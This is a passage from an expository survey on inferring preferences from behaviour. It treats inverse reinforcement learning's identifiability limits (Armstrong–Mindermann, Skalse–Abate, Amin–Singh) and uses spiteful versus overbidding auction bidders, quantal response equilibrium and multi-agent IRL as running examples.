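**worst regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst regret of the worst policy**

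This result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their reward. Another NIPS reviewer thought carrying it over to preferences had taken little work, and advised the authors to emphasise their result about simplicity instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later proved a related bound. If the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value for some reward.

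These are worst-case figures, and they don't measure how likely the worst case is. An assistant who thinks there is a 1% chance that the bidder wants to lose money expects a regret of 0.1 if he buys and 9.9 if he declines, so he should buy despite the bound. But he can't have learned the 1% from her bids, because data don't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict them equally well. To say how probable her policy is under a given reward, he must already have a view about which planners are likely.

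### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, and argue that the rule fails to pick out the true pair.

Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to compute the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. The rote bidder's program ignores the reward and returns (2v + 1)/3, and the greedy bidder's reward needs one extra line to check whether a bid equals (2v + 1)/3.

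Negating both a bidder's utility and her decision rule gives a description about as simple as the original. Suppose a spiteful bidder chooses the bid that maximises her own surplus minus her rival's. The negated description has her minimise her rival's surplus minus her own. This selects the same bid, but it assumes that she wants to help her rival and always chooses the worst bid for that purpose. Simplicity therefore can't tell a wish to harm the rival from a wish to help him.

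The final step in the argument is that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it includes information that the policy lacks about how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate, wine and everything else. It would also have to specify what counts as an error, on which people disagree. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People may likewise disagree about whether a bidder who pays 17 extra for the thrill of winning is acting on a preference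 or making a mistake.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The true pair could be very complex and still give the shortest program that generates the policy. Suppose a woman bids in a thousand auctions with different rules, and each time makes the best bid for someone with α = 1. The instruction "make the best bid for α = 1" generates all thousand bid functions and is shorter than a list of them. The rote bidder's program would then have to contain the spiteful bidder's program, or something at least as long, and the razor would favour spite. A NIPS reviewer complained that an earlier draft assumed the true pair was complex without justifying it, but found the reply persuasive.

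In the case of the thousand auctions, simplicity does seem to count against rote bidding and against a patchwork of a thousand unrelated errors. It counts much less against a selfish bidder who misread the instructions, because her program computes the same bids in the same way as a spiteful bidder's and needs only a short note that the formula it maximises is a misunderstanding. So even if the conjecture is false, some mistakes explain the bids almost as simply as spite does, and the negated pair, in which the bidder has goodwill but acts against it, explains them exactly as simply.

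A critic could also say that the argument proves too much, because it applies to physics as well. A physical theory combines laws with starting conditions, and one could write degenerate laws that merely list everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, replies that a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions, but that with preferences the choice matters because the assistant uses the reward without the planner. This isn't a complete reply, since physicists also use laws without the original starting conditions, to work out what would have happened under different ones. But they can often check such answers with a new experiment, whereas nobody can remove a bidder's spite, keep the rest of her mind the same, and see what she bids.

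### Does the result depend on the programming language?

Which explanation of behaviour is simplest depends to some extent on the language used to describe it. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for "selfish bidder who overestimates her value", which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as negating a planner and a reward or turning a policy into a rote planner, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

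In most of science, the choice of language for describing theories matters less as data accumulate, because theories that it unfairly favoured eventually make worse predictions. Here the competing explanations always make the same predictions, so more data cannot remove the advantage. A researcher who chooses a language because it favours the right answer is making a normative assumption without calling it one.

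The size of the constants is a more serious worry. In the published paper, "among the simplest" means within c bits of the minimum, for some c that seems small enough. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so a degenerate pair 20 bits longer than the true one would be about a million times less likely. A NIPS reviewer noted that the constant in the draft might be large and asked for an upper limit. The published version does not give one, so the theorem does not establish that degenerate pairs are nearly as probable as any other, only that they are nearly as simple.

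### Would a penalty on computation help?

The greedy bidder seems inefficient because she has to check every possible bid to find the one with the highest reward, and each check means working out her policy again. With whole-number bids from 0 to 100, that takes 101 calculations when one would be enough. A prior that penalised running time as well as length might exclude her. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly proposed that a reasonable planner should be quick to compute and much better than random at achieving its reward.

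Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent planner passes both, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner and its negated version also pass if a planner can read the code of its reward function, because it can then recognise a reward of the form "1 for whatever the policy does" and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof. A penalty on computation may even make the inference worse, since solving for the best spiteful bid takes more work than following a formula.

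Other proposals limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. They fail because the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, a bidder could follow a rote formula at values below 0.5 and love her own bids at values above it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler.

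### Are too many planners allowed?

Excluding planners that ignore their reward changes little, although it is natural to object to a proof that relies on one, since people's bids depend on what they want. Suppose a planner is perfectly rational except that its outputs for two rewards are swapped, so that it produces spiteful bids for a selfish reward and selfish bids for α = 1. This planner responds to its reward, but it still makes a selfish woman look spiteful. The swap is contrived, but an observer could not detect it from any behaviour, because the observer only sees what her planner does with the one reward she has.

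Requiring everyone to share one planner is a more promising restriction, since the observer can then see how that planner responds to different rewards. If two people behave differently, the restriction rules out the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards and would make them behave alike. But it doesn't rule out the greedy planner, because each person's reward could be for whatever she happens to do.

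More realistic explanations survive too. Suppose one subject bids (2v + 1)/3 and another bids v. If both are free of error and neither is spiteful, the first enjoys winning by (1 − v)/3 and the second doesn't care about it. If both overestimate their values by averaging, the first doesn't care about winning and the second dislikes it by (1 − v)/3. Under either planner the first gets more from winning than the second, and by the same amount. A shared planner fixes the difference between these two people's wants but not the wants themselves. (This calculation and the swapped planner are not from the literature.)

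Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that the result still holds when the planner stays the same across similar tasks. Someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves just like someone who minimises its negative in every task.

Shah and colleagues tried adding an assumption that people are close to optimal. They trained a neural network to infer both the planner and the rewards of simulated agents, some of them biased, that moved around a grid. When they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, planning with the rewards it inferred earned about 86% of the maximum on average. Without that initial training, the figure was 2.6% for each of the twelve kinds of agent tested. The theorem would lead one to expect this failure, although a network that has not first learned to plan might also fail for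 more ordinary reasons.

Requiring behaviour to be near-optimal rules out the negated pair, but in the auction it also favours spite over error as an explanation. Against a rival who bids (2v + 1)/3, a selfish bidder who does the same gives up, on average, a quarter of the profit she could have made, while a spiteful bidder with α = 1 gives up none of her utility. An observer who prefers the explanation with the smaller loss will therefore call a bidder who bids this way spiteful, even if she has only overestimated her value.

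A reader of Armstrong's post questioned whether a "true" pair exists. If a person's mind doesn't consist of a separate planner and reward, there are only more and less useful ways of dividing it. The same reader argued that common sense quickly rules out the absurd pairs. Someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when she could have stabbed herself, is evidently not doing the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy, but that a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all amounts to writing out the right one by hand. For the bidder, common sense rules out the last four rows of the table but doesn't settle whether she is spiteful or has overestimated her value.

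## What can a learner recover if it assumes how the person decides?

Armstrong and Mindermann's negative results hold because the observer doesn't know the planner. If a learner assumes, as most IRL methods do, that a bidder always makes the best bid for her purposes or follows the logit rule, her bids rule out some of the things she might want. How much they rule out depends on the assumed planner and on the variety of situations in which the learner observes her.

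### What the best choice reveals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the IRL problem in 2000, assumed that the agent acts optimally. Their main theorem, which Amin and Singh restate, turns a policy π into a list of inequalities that the reward R must satisfy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

**(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0**

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds those for a person who always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state if she keeps to her policy. So the inequality means she couldn't gain by taking action a once and then going back to her policy.

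When a bidder makes only one choice, the condition is that the option she chose is worth at least as much to her as any other. Suppose she can win an object at some net cost, and that if she doesn't, her rival wins it and makes a profit of 4. Winning is then worth w + 4α to her before the cost. If she accepts a net cost of 2 but refuses one of 4, the learner can infer that w + 4α lies between 2 and 4. Further offers would narrow the range, perhaps to 3.

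A reward of zero for everything always satisfies the inequalities, because someone who wants nothing can't do better by acting differently. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can exclude this trivial reward or reveal the units of reward. They call both problems "representational" and regard them as superficial. The formula for the bidder removes both, because it measures her utility in units of her own money, which means she can't be indifferent to everything.

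They call the remaining ambiguity "experimental", and the learner can remove it by watching the same person in the right environments. Their example is an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y and pass through it whenever y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls shows which is true. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the learner discovers that it likes y and roughly how much compared with x.

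If the learner can build any environment, the number of experiments it needs to find d rewards to within ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. The learner first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. It then offers each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, with each answer halving the range of odds left to search.

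The same method would work on the bidder, although Amin and Singh don't discuss auctions. The learner could offer her gambles over three outcomes that leave her with the same amount of money: she wins, nobody wins, or her rival wins and makes 4. These are worth w, 0 and −4α to her. If w = 1 and α = 0.5, the values are 1, 0 and −2, so she will give up a certain "nobody wins" for a gamble between the other two if her chance of winning is above 2/3. If w = 3 and α = 0, she will accept the gamble at any chance of winning. If w = 0 and α = 0.75, she will refuse every gamble. The learner already knows that w + 4α is 3, so it can work out both weights from the chance at which she starts to accept, and ten offers would fix that chance to within 0.001. The method requires a bidder who handles gambles without error and an experimenter who can arrange a sale that nobody wins.

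Real experimenters have less freedom. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the learner could choose only where to put the walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5, on average, for at least one square.

### When a win always hurts the rival by the same amount

IRL methods often describe each outcome by a few measurable features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For the bidder, the features are her own surplus, whether she wins, and how much her win costs the rival. If every win in the data costs him 4, the third feature is always four times the second, so the two are collinear and the data determine only the sum w + 4α. A measured pull of 3 towards winning could then come from joy of winning alone, spite alone or many mixtures of the two. The table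 shows how strongly three bidders who fit the data would be drawn to a win that cost the rival a different amount.

| w | α | Pull if a win costs the rival 0 | Pull if it costs him 4 | Pull if it costs him 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |

Even a learner who knew exactly how these bidders decide could not tell them apart by watching more auctions in which a win costs the rival 4. It would also need to see auctions in which a win costs the rival 10. If the pull rises from 3 to 6, the 6 extra units of harm have added 3, so α is 0.5 and w is 1.

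However, the rival's loss has to differ enough in the new auctions. If it rose only from 4 to 4.2, an error of 0.1 in measuring the change in her pull would make the estimate of α wrong by 0.5. If it rose from 4 to 10, the same error would make the estimate wrong by less than 0.02.

A learner that must give a single answer needs a rule for choosing among the pairs. Ng and Russell's rule, as Amin and Singh describe it, selects rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and adds a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros. Such a penalty on the two weights would make the learner pick the pair with the smallest w + α, which is (0, 0.75), or pure spite. But this choice depends on the units in which the programmer records the rival's losses. If they were recorded in tens instead of ones, the spite weight would be ten times as large, so the learner would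 minimise w + 10α and choose (3, 0), or pure joy of winning.

If the learner has not recorded the rival's payoff, it reports w = 3 for all three bidders. The fit is perfect, so the mistake can't be detected from the data, but the learner will also predict a pull of 3 in auctions where a win costs the rival 0 or 10.

If the rival's loss varies within the data, leaving it out does something stranger. Take the bidder with w = 1 and α = 0.5, let her follow the logit rule with λ = 1, and suppose that a win costs the rival 4 in half of the auctions and 10 in the other half. Her pull is 3 in the first half and 6 in the second, so a learner who can't see the difference will estimate about 4.5. When winning has a net cost of 3, she chooses to win 73% of the time overall, whereas a steady pull of 4.5 would raise this to 82%. The learner will attribute the shortfall to a lower λ. It will therefore describe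 a spiteful bidder as someone who loves winning and makes a lot of mistakes. (The calculations for these auctions are not from the literature.)

### Which rewards still look the same

Mistakes can also help the learner if it knows what kind they are. A selfish bidder with a value of 50, whose rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100, expects to earn about 11.1 from a bid of 33, 12.5 from a bid of 50 and 11.1 from a bid of 67. If she never errs, the learner sees her bid 50 every time, and rewards of 0, 1 and −1,000 for the three bids would explain this just as well. If she follows the logit rule with λ = 1, she bids 67 about a quarter as often as 50. The learner can infer from that ratio that the rewards for the two bids differ by ln 4, or about 1.4, which rules out the −1,000.

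In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate determine exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under three standard planners. For an optimal agent, these are the rewards that an "optimality-preserving transformation" turns into one another. Such a transformation may give each state any value, as long as the actions that were best still achieve that value and every other action falls short of it. For example, it could replace 11.1, 12.5 and 11.1 with 0, 1 and −1,000. The result assumes that the agent shows all of her best actions. If two bids tie for best and she only ever makes one, the learner may not even recover the full set of best bids.

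The other two planners are the logit rule and maximum causal entropy. Under maximum causal entropy, a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, so she tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. She might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections. For both planners, Skalse and Abate prove that only two transformations of the reward leave behaviour unchanged.

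One of them, potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a bidder enters an auction today and learns the result tomorrow, with γ = 0.9. Entering is worth nothing to her in itself, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If Φ is 5 for being in the auction and 0 everywhere else, entering becomes worth 4.5, winning 5 and losing −5. Discounted to today, entering and winning is still worth 9 in total, and entering and losing is still worth 0. So a learner can't tell from her choices whether she only enjoys winning, or also enjoys taking part and is sorry when it ends.

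S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a bid of 67 wins two times out of three. A bidder who gets 6 from winning and −6 from losing expects 2 from this bid. A bidder who gets −6 from winning and 18 from losing also expects 2, and the two will make the bid equally often.

Neither transformation changes how policies rank in the environment where the learner watched the person, so the learner can ignore both if it will only act for her there. They matter a great deal once the environment changes. If tougher rivals cut the chance of winning with a bid of 67 to one in three, the bidder who likes winning expects −2 from that bid, and the one who likes losing expects 10. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, as entering an auction that she is sure to lose is worth 0 under the original rewards and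 2 under the shaped ones when γ = 0.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest change of this kind removes any guarantee. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings can be opposite. Two rewards that fit the data perfectly can be at a distance of 1 in the new environment. This is less surprising given how large the redistributed rewards can be. With −6,000 for winning and 12,006 for losing, the bid of 67 still has an expected reward of 2, but this rises to 122 if the chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 0.66.

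Few people would find such a reward plausible, and a learner can exclude it by assuming, as the formula with w does, that a win is worth the same to the bidder whichever bid produced it. So the theorem gives no reason to expect estimates of w and α to fail in a new auction. But any confidence that they will carry over has to rest on the formula's assumptions, because the bids alone can't justify it.

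### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

People don't follow any of these planners exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask when a wrong model is harmless, meaning that every reward the learner could infer from the person's real behaviour is equivalent to the person's true reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

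| The learner assumes | It finds the best policies if she in fact | It ranks all policies correctly if she in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Chooses optimally and shows every best action | No guarantee, except in trivial cases |
| The logit rule with a given λ | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Follows the logit rule with any λ |
| Maximum causal entropy with a given bonus | No simple condition known | Maximises causal entropy with any size of bonus |

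The strict standard allows the logit learner to be wrong about λ but nothing else. If it assumes that λ is 0.1 when it is really 1, it will infer utility differences between bids that are ten times too large but in the right proportions. If the learner also assumes that a unit of her money is worth one unit of utility, even a wrong λ is no longer harmless. The learner can't rescale utility to compensate, so the error may end up in w or α.

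The looser standard permits any pattern of mistakes as long as the best action remains the most common. Noise meets this condition, but systematic error may not. If a selfish bidder with a value of 50 overestimates it and bids 67 more often than anything else, the logit learner will infer that 67 is her best bid.

Mistakes about the environment are even more dangerous. Any mistake about what each action leads to, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, and at that distance two rewards have almost nothing in common. A wrong discount factor can cause the same error in any environment where actions affect what happens later. It does no harm in a single sealed bid, which involves no waiting. But the rival's bids are part of the bidder's environment, so a learner that misjudges how the rival will bid can still make this error.

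Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. When λ = 1, a person who gets 0.001 more from winning than from losing chooses to win 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste 49.975% of the time. It would take millions of choices to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but they note that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. A learner could reasonably rule such people out.

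### People who change their minds

All of these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every step of delay. Psychological evidence favours hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate extend their analysis to this case in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

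In their example, a person with k = 1 is thinking of joining a gym. Joining has utility −1 now, exercising has utility −16 one step later, and the benefits have utility 30 one step after that. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to join and exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A "resolute" person exercises anyway. A "naïve" one joins and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never joins. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals of preference.

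A learner that assumed consistent preferences would have to infer that the naïve person likes paying for memberships, much as it might infer that an overbidder likes paying for victories. Knowing how she plans would only partly help. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows how she discounts, which of the three types she is and how noisy her choices are. Even so, in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, her behaviour fits several rewards that have different best policies for a consistent planner. The exception is when the consistent planner discounts the first step of delay exactly as she does, and even then the ambiguity remains in some environments. So an assistant who wanted to plan consistently on her behalf could not work out the right plan from her behaviour alone, however much of it he saw.

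### Learning from simulated people who err

These theorems describe the worst case. Two groups of researchers had earlier used simulations to test how well inference works with irrational people. In a simulation, the researcher knows each person's true rewards and can score the learner's guesses against them.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the biases of simulated agents instead of assuming them. Short-sighted agents saw only nearby rewards, and overconfident agents walked too close to danger. Hyperbolic discounters either gave in to small rewards along the way or took long detours to avoid temptation.

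In one version of the method, the learner watched the agent perform some tasks whose rewards it knew, and trained the network to reproduce the agent's behaviour. It then held the network fixed and searched for rewards that would explain what the agent did in other tasks. In the other version, the learner knew no rewards and assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation would have, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the learner was told some of the rewards. The networks of the time were part of the problem, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as networks did. Even with a better network, though, the method would still need tasks with known rewards. To learn a bidder's errors this way,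 we would need some auctions in which we already knew how spiteful she was.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave the learner an exact model of each bias. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and considered 64 possible sets of rewards. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each set. They compared a rational person with eight kinds of irrational people, including those who chose by the logit rule, were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events or looked only a few steps ahead.

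Chan and colleagues found that, with 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the biases help, because it used the most favourable strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

Irrational behaviour can help the learner because it varies more with what the person wants. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if the reward for speed was high enough. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, which is 0 if it assigns probability 1 to the true set and 1.39 if it assigns equal probability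 to all four. The log loss was 0.69 for the driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.38 for the one who planned seven, so the learner had discovered almost nothing about the second driver's rewards.

They also prove that a logit chooser's behaviour can reveal everything about her reward in cases where a rational chooser's behaviour reveals nothing. For example, if one option is always better and only the size of its advantage varies, a rational person always picks it, but a logit chooser makes fewer mistakes when the advantage is larger.

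These benefits depend on the learner having the right model. When it treated people with other biases as logit choosers with λ = 10, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person takes a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that expects only noise infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

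In many cases, however, the learner did better than under the logit assumption even when it knew the kind of bias but was wrong about its strength, or when it confused two forms of short-sightedness. By analogy, a learner who knows that a bidder overestimates her value may not need to know by exactly how much. But Chan and colleagues told the learner which kind of bias to expect, whereas someone watching an overbidder would first have to find out whether she has a bias at all.

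## What do beliefs about the other players add to the problem?

A spiteful bidder's best bid depends on how she thinks her rival will bid, which may not be how he really bids. Her beliefs about him are therefore a third unknown, alongside her motives and her errors.

### The same bids with half the spite

Morgan and colleagues consider a bidder with α = 1 who thinks her rival will bid his value. They find that she should bid (v + 1)/2 when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

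The calculation extends to any spite weight, written α′ here to distinguish it from the α of a bidder who expects equilibrium play. Suppose she raises her bid b by a small amount ε. With probability ε this takes her past her rival, and she pays about b for an object worth v to her. With probability 1 − b he still wins but pays ε more, which is worth α′ε to her. At the best bid the two effects balance, so b − v = α′(1 − b), which gives

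**b(v) = (v + α′) / (1 + α′)**

This is the same line as the equilibrium bid function for α whenever α′ = α/(1 + α). A woman who bids (2v + 1)/3 at every value may have α = 1 and expect her rival to bid as she does, or she may have α′ = 0.5 and expect him to bid his value. Nothing in her bids favours either reading. (The comparison is not from the literature, though it uses only Morgan and colleagues' model.)

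Beliefs can also hide spite completely. The table shows the best bid for someone with α = 1 and a value of 0.5, depending on how she expects a rival with value x to bid.

| She expects him to bid | Her best bid |
|---|---|
| x | 0.75 |
| (2x + 1)/3 | 0.667 |
| (x + 1)/2 | 0.5 |

In the last row she expects him to overbid so much that he would lose money if he narrowly won. Outbidding him would spare him a loss that she would have enjoyed, and this exactly cancels what she gains by pushing up his price. She therefore bids her value, as a selfish bidder would, and would do the same at any value above 0.5.

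In a second-price auction, beliefs about rivals complicate only the estimate of spite, because selfish bidders and those who enjoy winning have a dominant strategy, so their best bid doesn't depend on what they believe. If new information about a rival changes someone's bids, that is a sign of spite, and experimenters have used this as a test.

Economists usually assume that bidders' beliefs are correct, which lets them use the rivals' recorded bids in place of the beliefs. If two bidders both bid (2v + 1)/3, this assumption gives α = 1 for each. But two bidders with α = 0.5 would make the same bids if each wrongly believed that the other was bidding their true value.

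### Players who err and expect others to err

A common way to combine beliefs with mistakes is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In its usual form, every player follows the logit rule. To find an equilibrium, one guesses how often each player takes each action, calculates the expected utility of every action against those frequencies, and applies the logit rule. If the resulting frequencies match the guess, they form a QRE.

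Players in a QRE make mistakes in their own choices but, slightly oddly, know exactly how prone to mistakes everyone else is. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer's *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* studies a version in which players systematically underestimate how well others respond to payoffs.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) uses QRE to compare explanations of overbidding in first-price auctions. Subjects played two versions of an auction with the same equilibrium for selfish, risk-neutral, error-free bidders. In one version, bidding too high cost less relative to bidding too low than it did in the other. Subjects overbid in both versions, but more often in that one, as one would expect if errors play a part.

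They then added different motives and misjudgements to the error model. A model with only two parameters, one for noise and one for risk aversion, closely matched both the average bids and their spread. Joy of winning fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse than risk aversion.

A third model, in which bidders misjudge probabilities, gave essentially the same results as risk aversion. For example, a selfish, risk-neutral bidder who treats her chance of winning, p, as if it were p² maximises (v − b)p². The same bid maximises the square root of that expression, √(v − b) × p, which is the objective of a risk-averse bidder with ρ = 1/2. Grimm and Engelmann (2004), in *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*, note that the probability weights Goeree and colleagues estimated were close to quadratic.

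So an apparent taste may really be a false belief about one's chances. In the experiment reported in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, first-price bidders underestimated their probability of winning and overbid. When they received feedback on their predictions, they learned to predict correctly and then overbid significantly less. A fixed taste for safety would not explain this drop, although it could still explain some of the overbidding.

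Goeree and colleagues did not test spite, which Morgan and colleagues proposed as an explanation of such experiments only the following year. Without errors, a spiteful bidder with α = 1 and a risk-averse one with ρ = 1/2 make the same first-price bids. With errors they need not. Suppose each has a value of 0.6 and faces a rival who bids two-thirds of his value, so that their best bid is 0.4. The spiteful bidder loses as much utility by bidding 0.6 as by bidding 0.2. The risk-averse bidder loses 3.4 times as much by bidding 0.6, because that leaves her no profit at all. Logit errors would therefore scatter the spiteful bids evenly around 0.4 but keep most of the risk-averse ones well below 0.6. (This calculation isn't from the literature either.)

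Which explanation fits best may also depend on the auction. Grimm and Engelmann had pairs of bidders compete for two identical objects, and winners paid what they bid. Selfish, risk-neutral bidders should bid half their value on both objects. By a rough calculation, bidders with the usual estimate of risk aversion should bid about 0.67 and 0.55 of their value. Subjects' two bids were far apart, and 58% of the lower bids were below half the value. Some subjects said they used the higher bid to make sure of getting something and the lower one to make money. Grimm and Engelmann conclude that a joy of winning the first object fits better than risk aversion or misjudged probabilities, though not perfectly, since their own version of that model predicts that both bids will exceed half the value.

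Adding beliefs to the error model can improve its fit. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* reports an experiment with an object worth the same to every bidder, where even a selfish person's best bid depends on what she thinks the others know. A logit QRE model in which bidders differed in precision approximated the pattern of bids, and adding any one of three models of mistaken beliefs improved the fit. Because all three helped, the results are evidence that beliefs matter, but they only weakly indicate which beliefs people held.

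### How much can errors explain?

These comparisons assume that the errors take the logit form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked what QRE still predicts without that assumption. In the general model, each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors have mean zero, and players still correctly anticipate how often others take each action.

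They proved that this model can fit any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of being taken. This holds even if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution but may be related.

The selfish bidder from earlier shows how the proof works. With a value of 50, she expects 12.5 from bidding 50 and 11.1 from bidding 67. Suppose these are her only options and she bids 67 nine times out of ten. No logit rule could produce this, because it always makes the better bid more likely. But suppose she judges the bid of 50 correctly and makes the following error about 67:

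- **Nine times out of ten**, she overestimates it by 2. It seems to be worth 13.1, so she chooses it.
- **One time in ten**, she underestimates it by 18. It seems to be worth −6.9, so she bids 50.

Her errors average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, so she has no bias in the usual sense, yet she overbids 90% of the time. With different errors, the same behaviour would fit someone who was spiteful or someone who disliked winning. Haile and colleagues conclude that if the payoffs are unknown, behaviour in a single game may reveal nothing about them. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but is in one way more surprising, because it holds even though the planner must respond to the reward, its errors must average zero, and its beliefs about others must be right.

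Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied by restricting how players' errors depend on payoffs, which lets the model rule out some behaviour again. Two of their conditions matter most: players take better actions more often than worse ones, and they take an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. Under the first condition, a selfish bidder would not choose 67 nine times out of ten, so a bidder who does must want something besides money.

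One can also compare the bidder's choices across games with different payoffs. If her errors stay the same when payoffs change, a bonus of 1 for bidding 50 would raise the worth of that bid to 13.5, and she would choose it every time. If her errors can change with the payoffs, the bonus may have no effect. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) derived a test of this general kind that doesn't assume logit errors.

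Assuming a fixed error distribution is a strong assumption. Goeree and colleagues described their noise estimates in the 2002 auctions as consistent across the two versions, but Haile and colleagues report that a formal test in the same work rejected a fixed error distribution. These tests also treat payoffs as known, but an experimenter knows only how much money each bid earns, not w or α. If the test fails, the subjects may therefore have unusual errors or unusual motives.

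### Inferring several rewards at once

Multi-agent IRL, which economists and some computer scientists call inverse game theory, aims to infer a reward function for every player in a game. The learner observes all the players' policies and usually assumes that they form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. One approach applies ordinary IRL to each player in turn, treating the other players' policies as part of the environment. This assumes that each player correctly anticipated what the others would do.

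We can learn little about a game from seeing one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. In one version, they get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

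A learner that sees two hunters both hunt stag can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. It learns nothing about what a hunter would get if his partner hunted hare. The observation therefore fits a game in which stag is best whatever the partner does, and another in which a hunter would strongly prefer hare if his partner chose hare. A learner that picked either game could badly mispredict what a hunter would do with a new partner.

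Freihaut and Ramponi note that equilibria of a game can differ in value, whereas all optimal policies in a single-agent problem have the same value. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the two equilibria are worth 3 and 1 to each hunter. Requiring the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game would exclude many misleading candidates, but an observer normally sees only one equilibrium, and even one is generally hard to compute.

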